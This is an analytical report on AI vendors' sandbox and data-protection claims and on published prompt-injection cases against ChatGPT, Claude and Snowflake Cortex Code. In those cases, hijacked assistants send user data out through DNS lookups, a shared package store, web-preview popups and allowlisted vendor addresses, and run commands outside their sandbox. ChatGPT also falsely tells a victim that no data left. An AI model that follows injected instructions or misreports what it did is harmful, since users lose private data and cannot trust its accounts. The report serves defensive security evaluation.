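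OpenAI's wording for personal accounts has become harder to test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported in June that the setting blocked live access to connected services and any action that changed them. In the December text, OpenAI says it blocks these "when those actions conflict with its security protections". A live lookup would have disproved the June statement. Now OpenAI could reply that the lookup did not conflict with its protections, and the help page does not list which actions do. The new wording may describe the product more accurately, but customers can infer less from it.

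The statement about browsing is still easy to test. With Lockdown Mode on, a researcher can openly ask ChatGPT to load a new address on their own server, which could not have been cached. The result would not apply to connected apps.

### Anthropic and Microsoft on code execution

Anthropic states that the container for its developer code execution tool has no internet access, is fully isolated from the host and from other containers, and can open files only in its workspace directory. No setting turns the network on, so a single request from the container to an outside server would contradict the documentation.

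The same assurance does not apply to code that Claude runs in Anthropic's consumer app. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* said network access was on by default for Free, Pro and Max users so that Claude could install software packages. For Team plans, one passage said it was off by default and another said it was on for package sites only, so an administrator would have to check the actual setting.

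Anthropic also wrote there that turning off network access "eliminates this risk entirely", meaning the risk that Claude, after a prompt injection, sends data to an outside server. But Anthropic notes further down that MCP connections can still communicate with the outside whatever the network setting. It also warns on the same page that an attacker could trick Claude into leaking prompts, project files or data from connected services. It would be more accurate to say that turning off network access stops code in the sandbox from sending data out directly.

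Similar settings can also differ between Anthropic's products. In the government version of Claude, the allowlist applies to the tool that fetches web pages, and the application checks every redirect. In Cowork, the network settings do not apply to that tool, although Anthropic limits it to search results and addresses the user has shared. Neither product applies its allowlist to connectors.

Microsoft 365 Copilot and related agents run Python through a feature called code interpreter. As of April 2026, Microsoft said that each run starts with a new virtual machine, which the system destroys after the session, and that these machines allow no inbound or outbound traffic. These claims are easy to test because they allow no exceptions. Microsoft also says that blocking traffic "prevents the exfiltration of data", but this is true only of the code in the virtual machine. Results have to return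 to Copilot, and EchoLeak showed that Copilot could leak data through a web address in its reply without running any code.

Microsoft's statement does not necessarily apply to its other products. Azure Logic Apps also runs code in isolated virtual machines, but the customer has to enable network isolation.

| | OpenAI, Lockdown Mode | Anthropic, code execution for developers | Microsoft, code interpreter |
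|---|---|---|---|
| Component | ChatGPT features that use the web or outside services | The container that runs code | The virtual machine that runs Python |
| Boundary | Outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker | Internet, host, other containers, files outside the workspace directory | All network traffic, other sessions, Copilot's core services |
| Attacker | Someone who plants a prompt injection | Not specified | Malicious code |
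| Settings | Off unless a user or administrator enables it | Network always off; developer may reuse containers and add tools | None mentioned |
| Exceptions | Codex, enabled apps, altered answers, unknown techniques | Tools the developer runs elsewhere | None mentioned |

OpenAI's statement is the only one of the three written about prompt injection, which partly explains why it lists the most exceptions. Microsoft's is shorter and firmer because it covers a much smaller part of the product. A buyer who compared only the number of caveats would probably misjudge which assistant is safer.

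### How sandboxing affects a bounty verdict

Vendors expect people to run code in a sandbox. Listing its files or reading its system settings usually reveals only what any customer who rents a virtual machine could see. Researchers therefore need to show an effect outside the sandbox, and the vendor's documentation helps them identify one.

| Claim | Usually intended behaviour | Evidence that the boundary failed |
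|---|---|---|
| Code cannot reach the host | Running commands inside the container | An identifying command returns details of a machine outside it |
| Code cannot reach the network | Requests that fail or go to approved addresses | An invented secret arrives at an unapproved server |
| One tenant cannot reach another | Returning to one's own container | A file from a second test tenant appears |
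| Files outside a folder are closed | Changing files in the attached folder | Code reads a test file stored elsewhere |
| Displayed content cannot touch the main page | Running scripts inside the preview | The preview reads a test value belonging to the main page |

OpenAI excludes reports of model prompts and responses from its security bounty unless they have an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service within scope. It applies the same reasoning to sandboxed Python, asking for operating-system details as proof of an escape. OpenAI also states that code inside the sandbox runs under an account called "sandbox" and cannot see other users' processes, so a researcher who finds only that account is almost certainly still inside.

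Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, found this exclusion more useful than OpenAI's official documentation of the feature. The exclusion was in the rules by November 2024 and appears in a copy from November 2025. Parts of that copy may be older than its date, because it lists a maximum reward of $20,000, which OpenAI had replaced by then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes new rewards in November 2026 and mentions no change to the exclusion. Researchers should still check the live rules before submitting a report, because a change in scope could alter the verdict.

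The new rewards make it more important whether a flaw is classified as a security or a safety issue. OpenAI's security bounty now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or its developer platform, or up to $100,000 in exceptional cases. The safety programme, which covers hijacked agents, pays at most $7,500. OpenAI sends reports of access beyond a user's permissions to the security bounty. A researcher who escapes an empty sandbox could therefore earn more than one who makes an assistant forward a lawyer's mail, although stealing the mail does far more harm.

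A sandbox escape can also fall outside a bounty's scope. OpenAI reproduced one in Codex but rejected the report because the flaw was not in the default product, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026). Researchers should name the component they tested and quote the vendor's description of its boundary, so that the reviewer cannot answer with a statement about a different sandbox.

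If the sandbox held, the report should not call the flaw a sandbox escape. In the lawyer's case, a reviewer could correctly dismiss that claim and never consider the theft.

### What audits and tests can establish

Customers can rarely inspect a hosted sandbox, so vendors offer them audit reports. Anthropic offers a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate through its Trust Center. For the government version of Claude, it also offers a description of the security architecture and a summary of penetration tests. Microsoft says that the policies governing Copilot are "aligned with" standards including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. That is a weaker claim than saying an auditor examined code interpreter, so customers should check which products the reports cover.

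In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its own system and controls. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, usually by examining a sample. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation identifies and manages security risks within a stated scope. Neither standard requires the auditor to attack an assistant with prompt injections.

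Suppose an auditor selects 25 of a year's code changes at random and finds that a second engineer reviewed each one. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 11% of the year's changes could still have had no review. The result is also no evidence that the reviewers would recognise an unsafe outbound channel. If the company listed "the sandbox has no network route" among its controls, the auditor might inspect that setting directly, which would provide useful evidence about the sandbox but not about the forwarding tool.

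A penetration test can provide better evidence about injection if the testers were allowed to try it and tested the product with its tools connected. A summary that reports no serious findings is little use without the dates, the scope and the time spent. Customers should ask whether the test included the connectors they plan to use, because an assistant without access to email can pass a test that the lawyer's assistant would fail.

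Vendors' accounts of their testing cover different things. Microsoft says it tests code interpreter for correct execution, accuracy and speed, which shows whether the feature works but not whether it resists attack. On its security page, Microsoft also mentions threat modelling and regular security reviews but gives no results. Anthropic says it has attacked its file-creation feature in internal tests, and encourages organisations to evaluate the protections against their own requirements, but it gives no test results on the page where it says this.

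A published attack success rate can show how often a particular model followed a particular set of injected instructions, but not whether a connector can send mail without approval. Testing the connector can show that, though it doesn't measure how often the model will follow an attacker's instructions. Customers need both kinds of evidence, obtained with the settings they will use.

An independent researcher can disprove a vendor's statement with one verified leak. Customers can run simpler tests if the vendor's rules allow it. The lawyer's firm could create two test accounts and directly ask the assistant to forward a harmless message from one to the other. If the assistant sends the message without showing an approval dialog, the firm has found a channel an attacker could use. It should repeat the test when the vendor changes the product or an administrator adds an app.

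Logs can help detect a theft that the controls failed to prevent. The government version of Claude does not inspect outgoing content for sensitive data, but it can send the customer's security team a record of each tool call, including the tool, the connector, the outcome and whether the user approved it. The team could use this record to notice an unexpectedly forwarded email, but would need the mail server's records to identify the recipient if the log omits it.

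### Contract terms and false security claims

A contract can determine who pays for the damage from a prompt injection, and it can make a statement on a help page enforceable if the agreement includes it, but it does not make the injection less likely to work. Customers should check whether the vendor can change the documentation without their consent and how far the contract limits the vendor's liability. Software contracts commonly cap liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses, which may be most of the harm when a confidential settlement leaks.

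Anthropic tells Cowork users that "you remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf", including messages sent and data accessed. The lawyer could argue that Claude forwarded the mail on the attacker's behalf, and a help page carries less weight than a signed agreement. But a customer who wants the vendor to bear that risk should get that commitment in writing before connecting a mailbox.

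Data-protection law can add duties that do not depend on the sandbox. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer must apply appropriate security and report a personal data breach to the customer without undue delay. An assistant that sends personal data to a stranger could trigger the duty to report even if its code never left the virtual machine.

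A vendor may also face legal action if it misdescribes its security. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, without proving that the company intended to deceive anyone. In 2020 the FTC alleged that the video-meeting company Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could let it access customers' meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme, but paid no fine.

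The FTC's allegation against Zoom concerned a specific technical property that the product lacked. A prompt-injection case would often be harder to prove, because the statement that code runs in a sandbox remains true even when an injected prompt makes the assistant forward a customer's mail. A regulator would have to show that the vendor's statements as a whole led customers to believe their mail was safe. A promise to eliminate a risk "entirely" is easier for a regulator to challenge than a statement that a feature is "designed to help prevent" it. Clearly stated exceptions would help the vendor's defence if customers were likely to notice them.

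Investors can sue over a false security statement if they can prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023 after a major breach. The next year a federal judge dismissed most of the case but allowed fraud claims about a security statement on the company's website to continue. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. Companies that sell to US agencies can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act if they knowingly misrepresent their security to get paid.

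The outcome of any of these disputes would depend heavily on the vendor's exact words at the time. Vendors can revise a help page as easily as a hosted product, and OpenAI's description of Lockdown Mode changed within six months. Customers who rely on a security statement should save a dated copy of it and record the settings they have enabled.

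## Published cases that tested sandboxing statements

Between October 2025 and November 2026, outside researchers published at least six tests in which data or code got past a boundary that an AI vendor had described. Three concern ChatGPT and come from Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products. Two concern Claude, and one concerns a coding agent from the data company Snowflake.

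| Product | Claim tested | What the victim had to do | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, code environment | Code reaches only approved addresses | Ask Claude to work on a malicious document | Not by publication | October 2025 |
| Claude, prepared link | Same | Open the link and send the message | Partly, by publication | March 2026 |
| Snowflake Cortex Code | Commands run in a sandbox unless the user approves | Ask the agent to look at a malicious code project | 28 February 2026 | March 2026 |
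| ChatGPT, code environment | Code cannot make direct outbound requests | Paste a malicious prompt or use a malicious custom GPT | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 |
| ChatGPT, two accounts | One account's code environment is closed to another's | Paste a prompt, continue a shared chat or use a custom GPT | By publication | 8 September 2026 |
| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | Outbound requests that could carry data are limited | Chat with a malicious custom GPT | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

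A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and files and then share.

### No direct network access

OpenAI described ChatGPT's code environment as unable to make direct outbound network requests. Check Point Research tried an ordinary connection from inside the container, and it failed, consistent with that description. But the container could still look up domain names, and those lookups reached servers outside OpenAI, so they could carry data out without the container connecting to a website.

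To demonstrate the leak, the researchers built a custom GPT that posed as a personal doctor. The test user described some symptoms and uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name. The GPT replied with a normal-looking assessment, while the patient's name and the assessment arrived on the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not and that the file was stored in a secure internal location.

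An attacker using this method could steal only the most sensitive conclusion, which the model had already written down after reading the document. That conclusion is much shorter than the full document, so it is easier to send through a narrow channel.

Before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, ChatGPT normally shows the user an approval dialog with the destination and the data, and the user can refuse. In this case no dialog appeared. Check Point's explanation is that the model treated its code environment as unable to send data out, so it did not flag the transfer as needing approval. If that is right, the dialog failed as a second safeguard because it depended on the same mistaken assumption about the network.

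The victim had to start the attack unknowingly, either by opening the malicious GPT or by pasting in a prompt that the attacker had advertised as a productivity tip or a way to unlock paid features. A pasted prompt has features of both direct and indirect injection, because the user enters the text but the attacker wrote it. For disclosure, it is closer to indirect injection, since the person harmed did not intend the effect.

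The channel also let the researchers send commands into the container and receive the results outside the chat, bypassing the checks on ChatGPT's replies. Security people call this a remote shell. The commands ran inside the Linux environment that OpenAI provides for running code, and Check Point does not report escaping that sandbox to reach the host or another customer's files. The test therefore disproved the assurance about the network but not the one about the host.

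OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally, and it finished deploying the fix 38 days before Check Point published. Check Point does not say when it reported the flaw to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot calculate how long OpenAI took to respond or how long the channel stayed open after OpenAI's staff found it. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw and that the magazine had asked OpenAI for comment.

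Most customers would conclude from OpenAI's original sentence that code in the sandbox could not send their data to a stranger, which was wrong until February 2026. OpenAI could argue that the sentence ruled out only "direct" requests, and that a name lookup is not direct because it passes through intermediate servers. A vendor that wants to promise customers the broader protection has to cover every kind of traffic, including name lookups and other background services that a container uses without the customer's knowledge.

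### Separation between accounts

Check Point's second report concerned one of those background services. Code running in ChatGPT sometimes needs extra software packages. OpenAI supplied them from an internal package store, which ran on the commercial product JFrog Artifactory, so that it would not have to give the containers internet access. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact one another, but all could contact the store.

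IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* reports that the login details in each container let it download packages and attach short pieces of text to items in the store. Other accounts' containers could read that text. Check Point proved this by writing a harmless value from one account and reading it from another a moment later. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers calling the store a "shared clipboard".

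OpenAI states in its bounty rules that code in the sandbox cannot see other users' processes. Check Point's finding does not contradict this, but a customer who read it as a promise that accounts were separate would still have been misled, because two containers can exchange messages without seeing each other's processes.

The researchers then used the store to steal email. They left a task in it from the attacker's account. The victim, who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT, sent an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, collected the task, retrieved data from the victim's mailbox and left the result where the attacker's account could pick it up. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* reports that the only visible sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" note beside the answer.

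The attacker needed no server, because the stolen data travelled within OpenAI's own systems. A researcher who relied only on a server log would have found nothing, as would an employer watching for connections to unknown addresses. The evidence had to come from the second test account.

IlSoftware.it points out that an attacker could not pick a ChatGPT account at random and read its owner's mail. The victim's session first had to receive the attacker's instruction, and eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT. The data the attacker could then take depended on which apps the victim had connected. Someone who used ChatGPT only for chatting could lose the contents of the chat but not their email.

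These caveats apply more to the theft than to the finding about isolation. The harmless test value was enough to prove that the two researchers' accounts could exchange data, whether or not any model obeyed an injection. The injection put data worth stealing into that channel.

The channel had already closed by the time Check Point completed its report. OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the Artifactory instance involved, but eSecurity Planet does not say when, or whether OpenAI did so because of the report. The confirmation covers only that instance. If ChatGPT's containers still install packages, they must get them from another service, which would be safe only if one account's container could not write anything there that another's could read. A customer could reasonably ask OpenAI whether that is the case.

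Check Point warned that other companies' assistants might have the same weakness. This is plausible because many products combine isolated containers with shared internal services, but the demonstration covered only ChatGPT. Customers can reduce the damage from an undiscovered channel by disconnecting apps they don't use. eSecurity Planet also recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action.

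### Lockdown Mode and the web preview

OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to limit data leaving ChatGPT, not to block injected instructions, so a fair test must check whether data can still get out with the setting on.

Check Point got data out through ChatGPT's web previews, which run in a restricted browser frame. OpenAI had blocked ordinary attempts to open new windows. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that the frame's underlying permissions still allowed popups, and that the researchers found a way to open one that bypassed the block. The preview's restrictions, including those that Lockdown Mode relied on, did not apply to content in the popup.

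In the most serious demonstration, a malicious GPT sent the user's messages to the researchers' server during the chat. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that this happened in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop application, which opened the popup without a click. The Russian-language report *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия* notes that people using ChatGPT in a browser had to open the preview themselves. OpenAI plans to shut down ChatGPT Classic on 30 January 2027.

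The researchers also demonstrated a fake update notice in a window with ChatGPT's icon, and a way to log the user out and present a fake login page. The victim still had to click a download link to install malware.

As with EchoLeak, the "zero-click" label leaves out a condition, because the user had to choose to talk to the attacker's GPT. Someone careful enough to turn on Lockdown Mode might avoid strangers' GPTs, but the setting did not prevent them from using one. Some coverage claimed more than the demonstration showed. A TechRadar headline claimed access to the "entire chat history", whereas the Greek outlet Infocom describes messages being sent out during the conversation with the malicious GPT.

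On 18 September OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the sandbox permissions that made the attack possible. Check Point retried its method and confirmed that it no longer worked. A failed retest is more reassuring here than after a change to a model or a filter, because rewording the attack would not restore the capability OpenAI removed. Outsiders can also inspect the frame's permissions, since it runs in the user's own browser rather than on OpenAI's servers.

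The retest covered only the popup method. In late October another company, Parameter Labs, described a separate flaw in the same preview component. The Hacker News reports that an attacker could send someone a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation and, once the preview opened, run code with the victim's logged-in session. Opening the preview took one click, or none if ChatGPT opened it automatically. The attacker could then act as the victim within ChatGPT, which is worse than reading one conversation. Heute's *ChatGPT-Lücke legte private Chats offen*, apparently describing the same flaw, says that OpenAI fixed it on its own servers within eight days and that the researchers had tested it only in a controlled environment.

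OpenAI's statement about Lockdown Mode was incomplete, but it would be unfair to call it simply false, because OpenAI had said that the setting did not guarantee protection against data theft and that new techniques might defeat it. The statement listed the features that the setting restricted but gave customers no reason to suspect that data could leave through a web preview. The setting still closed several routes that attackers had used before, such as Deep Research's access to live web pages, and Clubic sensibly advises people with sensitive documents to leave it on.

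### When the approved address is the exit

An allowlist protects data only if the attacker cannot receive anything at the approved addresses.

In 2025, Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind "The Month of AI Bugs", found that OpenAI's check on web addresses in ChatGPT trusted an entire domain that Microsoft uses for cloud storage. Anyone can rent space there and see the requests that arrive, so Rehberger opened an account and had ChatGPT send information about a user's recent conversations to it. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he says he had found other usable addresses but this was the most straightforward.

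In October 2025 he reported a similar way to extract data from Claude. Anthropic had recently given Claude's code environment limited network access, mainly to install software packages. The list of approved addresses also included Anthropic's API, where developers can store files. If a user asked Claude to work on a document containing a prompt injection, Claude could upload data from the user's conversations to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter worked as designed, since every request went to an approved address, but it could not distinguish the attacker's account from the user's.

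Rehberger sent his report through HackerOne on 25 October. Anthropic closed it within about an hour, classifying the flaw as a model safety issue outside the programme's scope. After he published, Anthropic said on 30 October that data-theft flaws of this kind were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake. A report that begins with the leaked data rather than the injected text may be less likely to be ruled out of scope as a model safety issue.

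Anthropic could also argue that it disclosed the risk, because it warned in its documentation that Claude's new feature might expose data and advised users to watch what Claude was doing and stop it if necessary. That is a lot to expect of someone who has handed over a task to save time. The advice is also hard to reconcile with a setting that restricts network access to package sites, which most people would take as protection against this kind of theft.

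Five months later the security company Oasis described an attack on Claude that also sent data out through the vendor's own approved address. A link opened Claude with a message already typed in, part of which the user could not see. If the user sent the message, Claude followed the hidden part and uploaded information from earlier conversations to the attacker's account. By the time Oasis published, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text problem and was still working on the rest.

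The order of those repairs matters to customers because fixing the link blocked only one way to deliver the instructions. An attacker who found another, such as a document, could have sent data out by the same route. The more durable repair makes the filter check whose account a request is for, as well as where it is going. A proxy outside the sandbox can do this by accepting only the current customer's credentials.

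### Code that ran outside the sandbox

While the flaws in ChatGPT's web preview let page content run outside its browser frame, a flaw in Snowflake's Cortex Code let whole commands run outside their sandbox. Cortex Code is a coding agent that developers install on their own computers and connect to the company's databases. Snowflake designed it to run commands in a sandbox and ask the developer for permission before doing anything risky.

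The security company PromptArmor found that a prompt injection could defeat both the approval step and the sandbox. The developer only had to ask the agent to look at a code project from the internet that contained hidden instructions. The command safety check wrongly classified a command as safe, so no approval dialog appeared. The agent could also request that a command run outside the sandbox, an option intended for cases in which the developer had agreed. Because the approval step had failed, the command ran directly on the developer's computer.

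From there, an attacker could use the developer's existing login to read or delete data in Snowflake. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 5 February 2026, a few days after the product's release, and Snowflake fixed it 23 days later. Cortex Code is installed software, so users needed the new version to get the fix.

This happened without anyone breaking the sandbox's technology. The product allowed exceptions to the sandbox for legitimate use, and the check that controlled them could be fooled. A vendor can truthfully say that its agent runs commands in a sandbox without mentioning that the agent can ask to leave it. Customers of any such product should find out who can grant the exception and whether an administrator can remove it.

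### Tests that found no way out

Researchers occasionally write about sandboxes that held, usually because they found something else interesting. In July 2025 the Dutch company Eye Security described how it had gained full administrator rights inside the container where Microsoft Copilot runs Python. The researchers searched the container but found nothing valuable. They also saw no way to break out, because Microsoft had already patched the escape methods they knew of. Eye Security had reported the flaw that April, and Microsoft rated it moderate, paid nothing for the report and fixed it.

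This result gives only modest support to Microsoft's claim about the host, because one team tried known methods for a limited time. Still, an attacker in the same position would have had full control of a disposable machine and little else, so the outer boundary held after an inner one had failed.

A group of bug hunters published a comparable account of Google's Gemini in March 2025. They explored its Python sandbox without escaping from it, but found that a program file inside contained some internal code that Google had not meant to share. Testing only whether they could escape the sandbox would have missed this.

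Reports of successful attacks also include negative results. Check Point's March report describes a failed attempt to connect to the internet in the ordinary way. The attack it reported in September relied on a shared service because the containers could not contact each other directly. These details give customers some evidence that OpenAI's basic controls were in place and that the leaks went around them.

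### What the published cases can show

The published cases prove that specific claims were false or incomplete on specific dates, and the vendors' responses make most of the cases hard to dispute. OpenAI confirmed the underlying problem in the March case, the removal of the package store in September and the change to the preview frame later that month. These confirmations are stronger evidence than the number of articles about each attack. The reports in TechRadar, Clubic and Infocom are all based on Check Point's research, so they are not three separate tests.

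The cases cannot show how often sandboxes fail. To calculate a failure rate, one would need to know how many boundaries researchers had tested, and people rarely publish a test that found nothing. Let f be the true share of tested boundaries that fail, a the chance that a researcher publishes a failure, and b the chance that a researcher publishes a test in which the boundary held. The share of published tests that report a failure is then

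f × a ÷ [f × a + (1 − f) × b]

A long list of published failures is compatible both with sandboxes that usually hold and with sandboxes that usually don't, because researchers may publish failures more often than successes. In a hypothetical case, researchers publish 90% of the tests in which a sandbox's boundary fails and 2% of those in which it holds. If half of all tested boundaries fail, about 98% of published tests will report a failure. If only 5% fail, about 70% of published tests will still report one. With the same 5% failure rate, that share rises to 96% if researchers publish only 0.2% of the tests in which the boundary holds.

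Commercial interest strengthens this bias. In March, Check Point's head of research, Eli Smadja, told The Hacker News (2026) that organisations need "layered protection between themselves and AI vendors", which is the kind of product his company sells. A report that ChatGPT's sandbox had resisted every attack would not help sell it. Check Point Research's *AI Research* listing shows four publications between July and September 2026, and judging by their titles and summaries, none is mainly about a defence that held. Oasis and PromptArmor also sell security services.

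A company's financial motive is more likely to affect which products it tests, which results it publishes and how it words them than whether its findings are true. Inventing a leak would be a foolish risk for a company whose customers expect it to be right. Readers can give the demonstrated effect more weight than the headline, and treat recommendations to buy extra protection as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

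Some failures also never become public, so the bias runs in both directions. OpenAI said it had found the March problem itself. If Check Point had not also found it, OpenAI could have repaired its servers without telling anyone, as vendors of hosted products often do. A vendor may appear in few published cases because it tests its sandboxes thoroughly and finds many flaws itself, or because it is careless and nobody has looked.

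Vendors' testing rules also affect what researchers find, because they forbid exploring a host after an escape. This may partly explain why so many published cases involve a side route, such as a name lookup, a package store or an approved address, and so few involve an attack on the virtual machine or container itself. The pattern gives designers good reason to examine every service a sandbox can reach, but the small number of direct attacks is weak evidence that the underlying isolation is sound.

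The list also can't be used to rank vendors. Half of the cases concern ChatGPT, and one research team reported all of those, crediting Alexey Bukhteyev with at least two of the flaws. ChatGPT is also an obvious target because so many people use it. A team that finds one way out of a product learns how the product is built, which makes the next one easier to find. Several reports about one vendor may therefore reflect where researchers have spent their time as much as the quality of its sandbox.

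A better estimate would require researchers to register their tests before knowing the results. A vendor could invite several teams to test a fixed list of boundaries for a fixed period and let them publish every outcome, including the hours spent and the methods that failed. Even then, the results would apply only to the version tested. The vendors in these cases changed their products within weeks or months, sometimes because of the reports, so the old failures do not show that the same boundaries can still be crossed.
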